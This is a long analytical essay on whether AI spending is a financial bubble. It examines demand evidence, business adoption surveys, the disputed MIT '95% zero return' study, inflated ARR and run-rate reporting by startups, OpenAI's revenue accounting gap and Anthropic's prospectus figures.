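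The damage from a crash also depends on who the lenders are. Quinn told Harford that a crash has limited effects when banks stay out of the bubble, as he said they did in the 1840s. According to the Reuters column, however, the railway mania contributed to the banking crisis of 1847. The economist Sergi Basco wrote in November 2025 that commercial banks played a much smaller part in AI than in housing, but that nobody knew how the financial system would cope if huge AI companies defaulted. AI companies were by then borrowing more, which makes Bezos's comparison with the internet boom, funded largely by shares, less reassuring.

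### Good and bad bubbles at the same time

An industrial boom can also carry the danger of a banking crisis, although Bezos contrasted the two. "Industrial" describes what investors' money buys, while the banking crisis he cited was dangerous because of who had lent the money. American companies laid some 30,000 miles of railway track between 1865 and 1873, and the lines helped create a continental market. Then Jay Cooke & Company, a bank heavily involved in railway finance, failed, and the panic that followed led to a depression that lasted the rest of the decade.

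Thornhill thinks AI probably has both kinds of bubble too. In October 2025 Palantir's shares cost 225 times its expected annual earnings. When one investor buys those shares from another, the money goes to the seller rather than into building anything. High share prices can help a company raise money for new projects, but much of what people overpay in a bubble never pays for engineering or construction.

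Some of the money that does get there is also wasted. In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive*, DeLong distinguishes plain overbuilding from projects that lose money for their owners but help everybody else. Both look the same in an investor's accounts, and a typical boom contains plenty of each, along with some fraud. YouTube and Netflix do not show that the fibre boom as a whole was worth its cost, because the money could have paid for something else.

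The fibre boom may have helped cause the kind of bubble that Bezos condemned. After the crash of 2000, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to as low as 1%, and the government ran large deficits. These measures kept the downturn mild, but according to the Reuters column, the low rates set off the housing boom that ended in the crisis of 2008. Low rates were not the only cause of that boom, so the internet bubble was responsible for at most part of the damage.

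## The case that demand justifies the spending

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told Edwards that his company had "more demand than supply" and that AI had years, if not decades, of growth ahead. He limited his comments about the short term to Microsoft. Ami Badani, head of strategy at the chip designer Arm, said that suppliers could not make chips fast enough. She thought only power and computing capacity were holding AI back, and she was not worried about a bubble.

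Nicolas Sauvage of TDK Ventures also saw no oversupply, even with every company racing to build. Francois Chadwick of Cohere told CNBC that "demand is definitely there". Navrina Singh, whose startup Credo AI helps companies manage AI risks, told CNBC that month, "I don't think we are in a bubble", according to *AI anxiety on the rise*, Newsio's copy of the CNBC report. All of these people had a stake in the boom, but Smith and Badani could also see their companies' order books, which outsiders could not.

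Emily Fontaine, who runs a $500 million venture fund at IBM, told Edwards that a "ridiculous amount of money" was going into AI startups: $160 billion so far that year in the United States alone, compared with $104 billion in 2024. She still expected it to pay off, because IBM's clients were adopting AI quickly. Magnus Grimeland, founder of the Singapore venture firm Antler, also thought a tremendous amount of money was going in at the wrong valuations. But he denied that there was a bubble, because real revenue lay behind much of the growth, according to Newsio's *VC founder*. Fontaine and Grimeland therefore disagree less than it seems with Avoyan, who objected only to the prices of particular startups.

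### What a shortage shows

A shortage means customers would buy more at today's prices than suppliers can deliver. The fibre companies of 2001 had the opposite problem, with 95% of their cable idle. A data centre that fills up on the day it opens starts earning at once, so a shortage is good evidence that suppliers have not yet built too much.

The shortage persisted into October 2026, nearly a year after Smith's remark, when Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, had grown 48% in a year despite late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. Azure sales reached $33.17 billion in the quarter, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue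 beat*. Microsoft's business customers had also signed contracts for $677 billion of products and services that it had yet to deliver, 73% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). That total includes ordinary software as well as AI.

Some of the biggest customers, however, are AI companies that rely on investors' money. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on computing from Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, or about $6.8 billion a year, whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft can count on that money only while Anthropic can pay, which depends on Anthropic's own customers and investors.

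Suppose an AI company spends $100 million a year on computing and charges its customers $60 million, while investors cover the other $40 million. The cloud provider sees $100 million of demand. If the investors stop paying, the AI company has to raise its prices by two thirds to cover the computing bill. Suppose half of its customers then leave. It now needs only $50 million of computing, so the cloud provider loses half of its sales to that company. The provider's accounts would have looked the same before the funding stopped if customers had been paying the full cost.

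A shortage is also evidence only of present demand. Customers who fear missing out may reserve more capacity than they need, or request the same capacity from several suppliers. Suppliers may then finish their new data centres just as those customers cut back. Ben Harburg of Novo Capital told CNBC that there had probably been too much exuberance about data centres, and that he saw more of a bubble there than in AI products.

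Demand from businesses that pay out of their own earnings is more reassuring because it does not depend on the next funding round. Microsoft had sold 30 million paid subscriptions to its Copilot assistant by mid-2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier, according to Herrera. In the next quarter the number of people using Microsoft 365 Copilot rose by 50%, although chief executive Satya Nadella would not tell analysts how many subscriptions that meant. Microsoft's customers can still cancel if Copilot does too little for them.

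### Whether AI companies could charge more

Sauvage's claim that AI companies could open the "revenue tap" whenever they chose depends on how many customers would stay after a price rise. A company that raises its monthly price from $20 to $30 takes in more money as long as it keeps more than two thirds of its customers. If it was losing money on each customer, it may be better off even after losing more than a third of them, but its falling revenue would then make a valuation based on growth hard to justify.

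*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that running costs had already limited AI use at about 20% of organisations. Even so, most respondents expected to spend more on AI in the coming year. Many companies could probably bear a moderate price increase, but a sizeable minority would use less AI.

Companies that sell AI applications have less room to raise prices than model developers do. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the same thing with an AI coding tool. Higher application prices give customers another reason to build their own. The model developer gets paid either way, since the coding tool runs on its model.

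Model developers also face competition from each other. Anthropic overtook OpenAI during 2026 as the AI provider with the most paying businesses, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses payment records from Ramp, an American spending-management company. Many businesses pay for both, so Anthropic may have gained customers without OpenAI losing any. But these businesses can easily shift work to the cheaper provider.

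Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core platforms, said in June 2026 that many customers were asking whether all the agents they were running (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) provided any value. One of OpenAI's responses was to make its models more efficient, so that customers could do more for less money, Nolan (2026) reported in *Europe's AI wake-up call*. At the same Paris conference, Yann LeCun, who used to head Meta's AI research and now runs a rival company, warned of a "big bubble explosion" if AI companies failed to cut costs fast enough.

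Falling costs would let AI companies become profitable without raising prices, if competition did not force them to pass all the savings on to customers. This route to profit is more believable than Sauvage's tap, but it is slower and no single company controls it.

### The study that found no return in 95% of cases

Jarek Kutylowski of DeepL agreed with Chadwick that there was a lot of demand. But he said businesses were struggling to adopt AI, and he did not expect every organisation to have figured it out in 2026. Chadwick's own company, Cohere, had met the same problem. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang had said earlier in 2025 that "everyone is tired" of trial projects, and that AI firms would have to win back clients put off by failed trials, according to BetaKit's *Amid AI proof-of-concept fatigue* (2025).

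The best-known evidence for this view is a report from Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) group that develops ways for AI agents to work together. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, on which businesses had spent $30 billion to $40 billion. In the first half of 2025, they interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

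The 95% seems to come from the last column of these figures.

| Share of organisations that had | General tools such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot (a small trial) | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

Only 20% of the organisations had tried a custom tool, so the 5% that succeeded were a quarter of those that tried. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who criticised the report, compared the 95% figure to counting people who have never been on a date as having a failed marriage. For general tools, four out of five pilots led to successful use. Challapally and colleagues added to the confusion by describing their result variously as 95% of organisations getting no return, 5% of pilots earning millions, and a 95% failure rate for AI products.

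Their standard of success was strict as well as vague. In the main text, a custom tool succeeded if users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, the tool had to be in use beyond the pilot with measurable results. The researchers measured the return six months after the pilot, which they acknowledged might be too soon for complex systems. A project that had broken even, or that would pay off in its second year, could easily count as a failure.

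The sample was also too small to support a precise number. Wiblin reckons the 5% stands for two or three of the 52 organisations. If it was three, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16% even with a random sample, and the researchers did not pick the organisations at random. Fortune (2025), whose article made the report famous, gave much larger samples of 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees.

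Wiblin also complains that all four people behind the report were developing or selling agent technology. They concluded that business AI was failing because most tools could not remember or learn, and they recommended agent systems, naming NANDA. They may well be sincere, and may even be right, but readers who took the report for disinterested research from a famous university were misled.

The report's less famous findings are more relevant to the question of a bubble. Workers at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised tool for analysing contracts, yet she kept using ChatGPT for drafting. If her experience was typical, the companies that make popular general models stood to gain at the expense of small startups that sell specialised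 tools.

### How many businesses use AI

Fontaine told Edwards that adoption among large companies had risen from 26% to 43% "over the last few months", without giving a source or defining adoption. Several better measures were available by late 2026, but they disagree widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares McKinsey's survey, Ramp's payment records and a US Census Bureau survey. The table adds a survey of executives from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) and a later Census figure from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

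| Source | Businesses using AI | Who and what the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | 89% | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May–June 2026; regular use in at least one part of the business |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia; active use |
| Benaich (Ramp) | 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's records, September 2026; paid for AI that month |
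| Kent Applied (Census Bureau) | 24.6% | US employers of all sizes, September–October 2026; any use in the past two weeks |

Much of the gap comes from company size. The Census Bureau gives a café with three employees the same weight as a bank with 30,000, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Its survey is the most representative of the four, though only about 10% of the businesses responded.

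The Ramp figure is the best evidence that businesses pay for AI with their own money. It leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. It also covers only businesses in Ramp's records, so FRED Blog's summary that "more than half of all businesses" pay for AI is too broad. A business that cancels drops out of the next month's count, so a rising total means that more businesses are starting or resuming payment than stopping, but it doesn't show how many of last year's customers have left.

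Some companies had lost customers before Web Summit. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding startup Replit, said in the same CNBC report as Singh that many people had tried vibe coding early in 2025, when the tools were worse, and had been disappointed. He said a lot of companies in that market were making less money than before.

In the summer of 2025, the share of American companies with more than 250 employees that used AI fell from 13.5% to about 12% in the Census survey. Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, considered this a worrying sign. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from using AI to produce goods or services to using it for any business function, so the figures before and after are not directly comparable. But under the new question, use at large companies rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to Willison (2026),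 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Fontaine was right about the direction, but a rise of 17 percentage points within a few months would be much faster than any in these data.

Growth in AI use also accelerated across all American businesses. The share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 19.8% in early May 2026, and then to 24.6% by early October. Businesses had forecast less growth than this. In the first months of 2026, only 20% to 23% expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In 2023, by contrast, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, as TechInformed reported from a government working paper.

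Most of this use is still shallow. In Bonney and colleagues' survey, 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Shallow use leaves plenty of room for growth, which Smith and Badani were counting on, but it also makes AI easier to give up.

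### Whether the customers benefit

In the long run, businesses will keep paying for AI only if it earns or saves them more than it costs. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) likewise says that data centres are worth their price only if the companies that rent them become more productive.

In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit. That is far more than the 5% in the MIT report, but it counts any gain, however small. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its effect as significant. Neither share had risen in a year, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had grown from 38% to 44%. All these figures are respondents' own judgements, and few companies can know what their profit would have been without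 AI.

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the past three years and got a bleaker answer, with nine in ten reporting that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. They answered in early 2026 at the latest, before large companies' use of agents grew rapidly that year, so their answers may understate AI's effect by December.

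A few large companies say they are already seeing financial returns from AI. DBS, a Singapore bank, expected AI to bring in more than 1 billion Singapore dollars (about $768 million) of extra revenue in 2025, up from 750 million the year before. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was breaking even on the roughly $2 billion a year it spent on AI. Both claims come from a CNBC report, as copied by Newsio. But DBS had worked on AI for more than a decade, so some of its gains probably come from older methods rather than the products behind the boom.

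*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that firms that use AI more widely tend to perform better commercially. AI may be the reason, but successful firms also have more money to spend on new technology.

Many businesses pay for AI that most executives cannot see working, which can make sense because a basic subscription is cheap compared with an employee. Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year and uses an AI tool that costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. The tool pays for itself if it makes that person 0.24% more productive, which is about five hours of work a year. Executives would not notice a gain that small in the company's accounts. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, so many of these small purchases are probably worthwhile.

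The same reasoning does not apply to heavy use of agents. If a company spends $20,000 a year on AI for each of those employees, it needs a 20% gain, and its finance department will want evidence of that gain.

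## How much reported AI revenue is real and likely to last

Some investors distrusted AI companies' revenue figures well before Web Summit. The phrase "vibe revenue" was at least six weeks old when Hovhannes Avoyan used it in Lisbon. In September 2025, *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’* (Garfinkle, 2025) quoted an unnamed venture capitalist who complained that "so much of this is essentially vibe revenue".

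While Avoyan meant startups with hardly any sales, that investor meant startups whose customers were only trying a product out, and contrasted them with Google signing a data centre contract. Garfinkle points out that sales to such customers are revenue, but not recurring revenue.

Circular financing is another source of doubtful revenue, though neither man called it that. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Some of the money they invest returns to them as cloud sales, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic would buy from them without their investment, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. This makes Amazon's and Google's revenue doubtful, but Anthropic's own sales are doubtful in the same way only where its customers are spending their investors' money.

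### How annual recurring revenue used to work

Startups usually announce their sales as annual recurring revenue (ARR), a measure that became popular in the 2000s with companies that rent out software over the internet. A business customer typically paid a fixed yearly price for each employee who used the program. A company with 100 customers, each paying $200 a year for each of 50 employees, had ARR of $1 million. If customers accounting for 5% of that left within a year, and the others added enough employees to bring in another 15%, ARR would reach $1.1 million without any new customers.

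Software companies kept ARR separate from contracted ARR and accounting revenue. Contracted ARR also includes customers who have signed but whose service is not yet running or who are not yet paying. Accounting revenue includes only what the company has already delivered. Garfinkle reports that 80% to 90% of contracted sales typically turned into ARR, so investors could make a decent forecast from either figure.

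Accountants do not sign off on ARR, because accounting rules deal with past sales. The measure depended on everyone defining it the same way. Anna Barber, a partner at the venture firm M13, told Garfinkle that this shared definition had made the numbers "a lot harder to fudge", but that it no longer existed.

Recurring revenue is a poor measure for AI products because many customers are still experimenting and sign up only for short trials. Many also pay by the amount of text the model processes, so their bills can double or halve from one month to the next. Nnamdi Okike, co-founder of the venture firm 645 Ventures, said investors had wanted to keep treating startups as predictable software companies and had counted other kinds of sales as "recurring" revenue. He thought investors needed new measures for AI.

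### How startups stretch the figure

One investor told Garfinkle about a young defence company whose founder claimed $325,000 of ARR from a big contract. When the investor asked about the deal at their second meeting, the founder said it was a two-week pilot and that he had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying at the same rate. If he annualised the pilot's price by multiplying it by 26, the customer had paid $12,500.

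Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were including in recurring revenue pilots, one-off deals or contracts that had not started. One of the investors described signed contracts worth $1 million a year that the customer could cancel after three months without giving a reason, so each guaranteed only about $250,000.

In April 2026 Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal AI startup Spellbook, publicly called inflated revenue figures a "huge scam" and accused the biggest venture funds of supporting it and misleading journalists. The following month, TechCrunch interviewed more than a dozen founders, investors and startup finance specialists to check his claim for *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups*. Many confirmed that exaggeration was common. The main trick was to announce contracted annual recurring revenue (ARR) as if it were ARR.

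Their examples differ a great deal in size.

| Who described the case | What the startup reported | What lay behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A venture capitalist | Contracted ARR 70% higher than ARR | Many of the additional sales would never materialise |
| Several investors | More than $100 million of ARR | Only a fraction came from customers who were already paying |
| A startup's employee | $50 million of ARR | The true figure was $42 million |
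| A startup's former employee | ARR that included a large customer | The customer was on a free pilot that lasted a year and could cancel |

The $8 million gap in the third case is the least worrying, because a startup growing 10% a month would close it in about two months. In the first case, a startup that announces $17 million has only $10 million of ARR, and it may never collect much of the rest. Contracted ARR can be a fair measure if the company subtracts the revenue it expects to lose from customers leaving or buying less, as the venture firm Bessemer recommended in 2021. But the company would then have to admit how many such customers it expects.

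Discounts make revenue easier to exaggerate. Suppose a customer signs for three years at $100,000, $100,000 and $400,000. The startup can report the average, $200,000 a year, while collecting only $100,000 in each of the first two years, and the customer may leave before the third.

Investors often know the real numbers. The employee who described the $8 million gap told TechCrunch that investors could see the correct figure in the company's books, and the board in the last case knew about the free pilot. Investors tolerate the exaggeration because a startup that looks like the winner in its market attracts better staff and more customers. So the people most likely to be fooled are job applicants, customers and newspaper readers. Inflated ARR therefore cannot by itself explain why investors pay so much. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Garfinkle that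 investors were already so eager to put money in that they wanted a higher ARR to justify a higher valuation.

Neither inquiry establishes how many startups do this or identifies a company that misreported its figures. Most of the detailed accusations are anonymous. The best-known critics are Stevenson and two executives who backed him, Jack Newton of Clio and Ross McNairn of Wordsmith. All three run companies that sell legal AI and could benefit from criticizing their rivals. The investors' admissions are more convincing because they reflect badly on their own industry. One told TechCrunch that investors could not object because everyone had a company doing it.

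### What a run rate can hide

Some founders instead use ARR to mean "annualised run-rate revenue", which may project a year's revenue from the sales of a single week or even a day, whether or not anyone has subscribed. One investor told Garfinkle that founders ten weeks into a startup training programme thought it reasonable to annualise whatever they had earned in week nine.

Suppose a startup sells $100,000 in a month and reports an annual run rate of $1.2 million. If 20% of its customers leave every month and none join, it sells $80,000 in the second month, $64,000 in the third and less than $9,000 in the twelfth. Its sales for the year total about $466,000. The run rate was about two and a half times that amount, although the startup reported its first month's sales correctly.

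| Customers lost each month | Sales in month 12 | Sales over the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 2% | $80,000 | $1,076,000 |
| 5% | $57,000 | $919,000 |
| 10% | $31,000 | $718,000 |
| 20% | $9,000 | $466,000 |

In practice, new customers can hide the departures. The startup that loses 20% a month can keep its sales steady by winning $20,000 of new monthly business every month. Its run rate then matches its actual revenue for the year. But over the 11 months after the first, it has to replace $220,000 of monthly sales, more than twice what it began with. It can do that while the public is keen to try AI products, but perhaps not for long afterwards.

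A run rate can also be too low. A startup with monthly sales of $100,000 has a run rate of $1.2 million, but if its sales grow by 10% a month, it will sell about $2.1 million over the year. Investors in a fast-growing company therefore have good reason to look at its run rate, as long as they also know how many customers are leaving.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

The two largest developers of AI models also publicise run rates, and in October 2026 how they calculate them became a problem for the stock market. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. In late September, media reports had put the figure at $70 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

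Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the gap to the accounting for sales through partners, such as cloud providers that offer AI models to their own customers. OpenAI had not lost any customers. Anthropic counts these sales gross, recording everything the customer pays as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts certain partner sales net, recording only its own share. For example, suppose a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $30. Gross accounting records $100 in revenue and a $30 expense, while net accounting records $70 in revenue.

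| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Provider's cut, listed as an expense | $30 | none |
| Left for the AI company | $70 | $70 |

Accounting rules allow both. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Mills that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who must deliver the product.

According to Mills's sources, the $70 billion came from trying to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors reasonably wanted to compare the two companies. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) had already cautioned that the companies might measure revenue differently. But the restated number then circulated as if it were OpenAI's ordinary run rate.

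By Ehsan's calculation, Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. On a gross count, customers were spending almost the same amount on Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, but on each company's own count, Anthropic was 42% bigger. Part of that difference would remain if Anthropic counted net, as OpenAI does. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the marketplaces kept 20% of those sales, net counting would lower Anthropic's run rate by about $7 billion, to $64 billion. OpenAI's partners seem to keep a good deal more.

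Mills's explanation involves only partner sales, so it does not support a separate claim that OpenAI annualised its advertising sales from a single day. TechCrunch found that some startups do extrapolate from one day, but OpenAI could have produced a gap of $20 billion without doing so.

Share prices fell at once. The Nasdaq lost 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August, and the S&P 500 lost 0.5%, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8%. Oracle, which has contracts with OpenAI worth billions of dollars, fell 5.5%, Intel 5.3%, AMD and Broadcom about 4% each, and Nvidia 2.9%. Both indexes had opened lower before the report appeared, so it did not cause the whole decline.

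The reaction was partly a mistake. Customers were spending as much on OpenAI's products as investors had thought, so the news did not weaken the evidence of demand for AI. But OpenAI can pay its suppliers only with the money it keeps. An Oracle shareholder who had believed that OpenAI took in $70 billion a year had good reason to be less confident that OpenAI could pay its bills after learning that the figure was $50 billion.

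OpenAI also told its investors that its run rate had grown 77% during the third quarter, and that of its business division 107%, according to Wheatley. If the 77% is growth within those three months, the company's run rate was about $28 billion at the end of June.

### How Anthropic's run rate compares with its accounts

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it could sell shares to the public, and it announced the share price on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The cover of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), carries the usual notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the accounts for 2026 are unaudited. But investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are much more trustworthy than a founder's post on social media.

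They also make it possible to check the run rates that Anthropic had been announcing. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13, because 13 periods of 28 days come to 364 days, and then adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. A Reuters columnist had obtained this formula from an unnamed source in May, as Willison (2026) noted, and the prospectus confirmed it. For example, usage fees of $5 billion in 28 days and subscriptions of $1.33 billion a month would give $65 billion plus $16 billion, or $81 billion, which was Anthropic's actual run rate on 31 October.

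Anthropic's earlier run rates closely matched the revenue it booked in the same quarters. The company announced in May 2026 that its run rate had passed $47 billion, according to another post by Willison (2026). That is about $11.8 billion a quarter, and Anthropic booked $11.6 billion from April to June. The $65 billion run rate for July implies about $16.3 billion a quarter, and Anthropic booked $17 billion from July to September. The run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 would have been far too low as a forecast, since Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the next nine months.

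The figures below come from Rijo's and Nolan's reports and from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The first-quarter operating result is calculated from the half-year total.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
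| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Growth slowed more over the summer than the quarterly figures show. Between July and the end of September, the run rate rose by only about 9%, from $65 billion to $71 billion. It then rose 14% in October alone. Ehsan warns that one strong month can push a run rate up quickly. Anthropic warns investors that holidays can distort the figure, and it expects growth to slow, perhaps sharply.

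Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak summer mainly to the products. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though some also claimed that usage drops in those months anyway. He expected growth to pick up by the end of the year, and the October figure supports him. If he is right about the cause, Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on whether its latest model is better than its competitors'. That would make its revenue much less secure than that of older software companies, whose customers rarely left.

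### Whether the model developers are losing money

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has reported. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's shares became more valuable, the notes did too, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though Anthropic pays nothing. Mowshowitz dismisses the loss on these grounds. He is mostly right, but Anthropic still lost about $9.7 billion from January to September excluding such revaluations, and its operating loss accounts for only $1.3 billion of that.

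The operating result is a better guide to whether customers cover the company's costs. Mills had warned in October that reports of a second-quarter operating profit left out the cost of paying staff in shares. The accounts show an operating profit of $974 million with that cost included. In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

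The adjusted margin in the table excludes donations and share-based pay. Excluding donations is reasonable if they are unusual, but share-based pay is an ordinary cost of employing people, and existing shareholders bear it when their stakes shrink.

Laura Chambers's remark that AI companies run at a massive loss no longer fits Anthropic's operations very well. They brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a deficit of $2 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra. The $6.6 billion excludes spending on long-lived equipment.

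Her remark fits OpenAI better, although outsiders know its finances mainly through leaks. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI burned $8.5 billion of cash in 2025 and projected internally that it would burn about $278 billion more from 2026 to 2030. That averages about $56 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run rate in September. The company evidently plans to depend on investors and lenders for years, so its revenue could be genuine and still not keep it in business.

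### How to tell lasting revenue from passing revenue

The best test of whether customers stay is to follow a cohort, meaning the customers who began paying in the same month. Suppose the January cohorts of two startups each pay $100,000 in their first month, $80,000 in February and about $65,000 in March. One cohort's payments then stay at $65,000 a month for the rest of the year, which suggests that customers who were only curious have left and the rest find the product useful. The other's keep falling by a fifth every month and are below $9,000 by December. If the founders report only total sales, new customers can make the two startups look identical.

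Companies more often publish net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers pay now divided by what the same customers paid a year ago. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) provisionally estimated Anthropic's at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%, pending better data from the prospectus. The prospectus put it at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together paying about nine times as much.

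This figure is the strongest evidence that Anthropic's revenue comes from more than curiosity, because customers who are only trying a product rarely increase their spending ninefold. But it is an average, so large increases by some customers can hide the loss of others. If ten customers each pay $10,000, then nine leave and the tenth raises its spending to $900,000, net revenue retention is 900% even though 90% of the customers have left.

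Anthropic's sales are less concentrated than that. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 annually rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, Ehsan reports. About 250 paid more than $10 million each. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, so losing one would hurt Anthropic, but the company would survive. Around 40 million smaller customers accounted for 26% of revenue over the previous 12 months, according to Sacra.

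Few of these customers have committed to keep buying, so usage can fall as quickly as it rose. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up 21%. Its signed contracts for services still to be delivered came to $13.8 billion at the end of September, or about two months of sales at October's run rate. A traditional software company selling yearly subscriptions would have a larger share of the next year's sales under contract.

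According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November 2026 that Stevenson's own company, Spellbook, had moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. An increase in a customer's spending with one developer may therefore not last, even if the customer never stops using AI.

Anthropic also expects to lose some revenue by its own choice. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found were breaking its rules.

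Retention means little if a company keeps its customers by charging them less than it costs to serve them. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of serving customers, shows whether this is happening. A company that takes in $100 and spends $40 on those costs has a gross margin of 60%. If it spends $120 instead, its margin is −20%, and growth at that margin adds to its losses. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the newsletter Augment Pulse called gross margin the number that most divides optimists from pessimists about AI developers.

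Even with the accounts, outsiders can only estimate Anthropic's gross margin. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, equal to 58% of revenue. Sacra warns that this does not establish a gross margin, because the total includes computing for purposes other than answering customers' requests, such as developing new models. If all of the spending had gone to serving customers, 42% of revenue would have been left before the cloud marketplaces' cut and other direct costs, or 71% if half of it had. Either way, customers seem to be paying more than the cost of the computing they use, which Chambers doubted.

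Computing had taken a smaller share of revenue in the second quarter, about 48%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts then took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, and suggests that cheaper competitors may have forced the cuts. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more. The short-term computing contracts explain much of the higher cost, and Anthropic expects to replace them with cheaper capacity.

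Anthropic's figures are little help in judging the small startups that Avoyan and the unnamed investor were complaining about. Private companies do not have to publish cohort data or gross margins, though their investors can ask for both. Garfinkle found that venture capitalists broadly expected customer retention, daily use and profit per customer to eventually replace ARR as the figures that matter.

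## Whether AI sales can pay for the data centres

On 12 November 2025, the day after most of CNBC's interviews, Philippe Botteri's venture firm Accel (2025) forecast that the world would need 117 gigawatts of new AI data centre capacity by 2030, enough to power the UK, Italy and Spain. Accel put the cost at about $4 trillion and said the owners would need about $3.1 trillion of revenue to pay it back.

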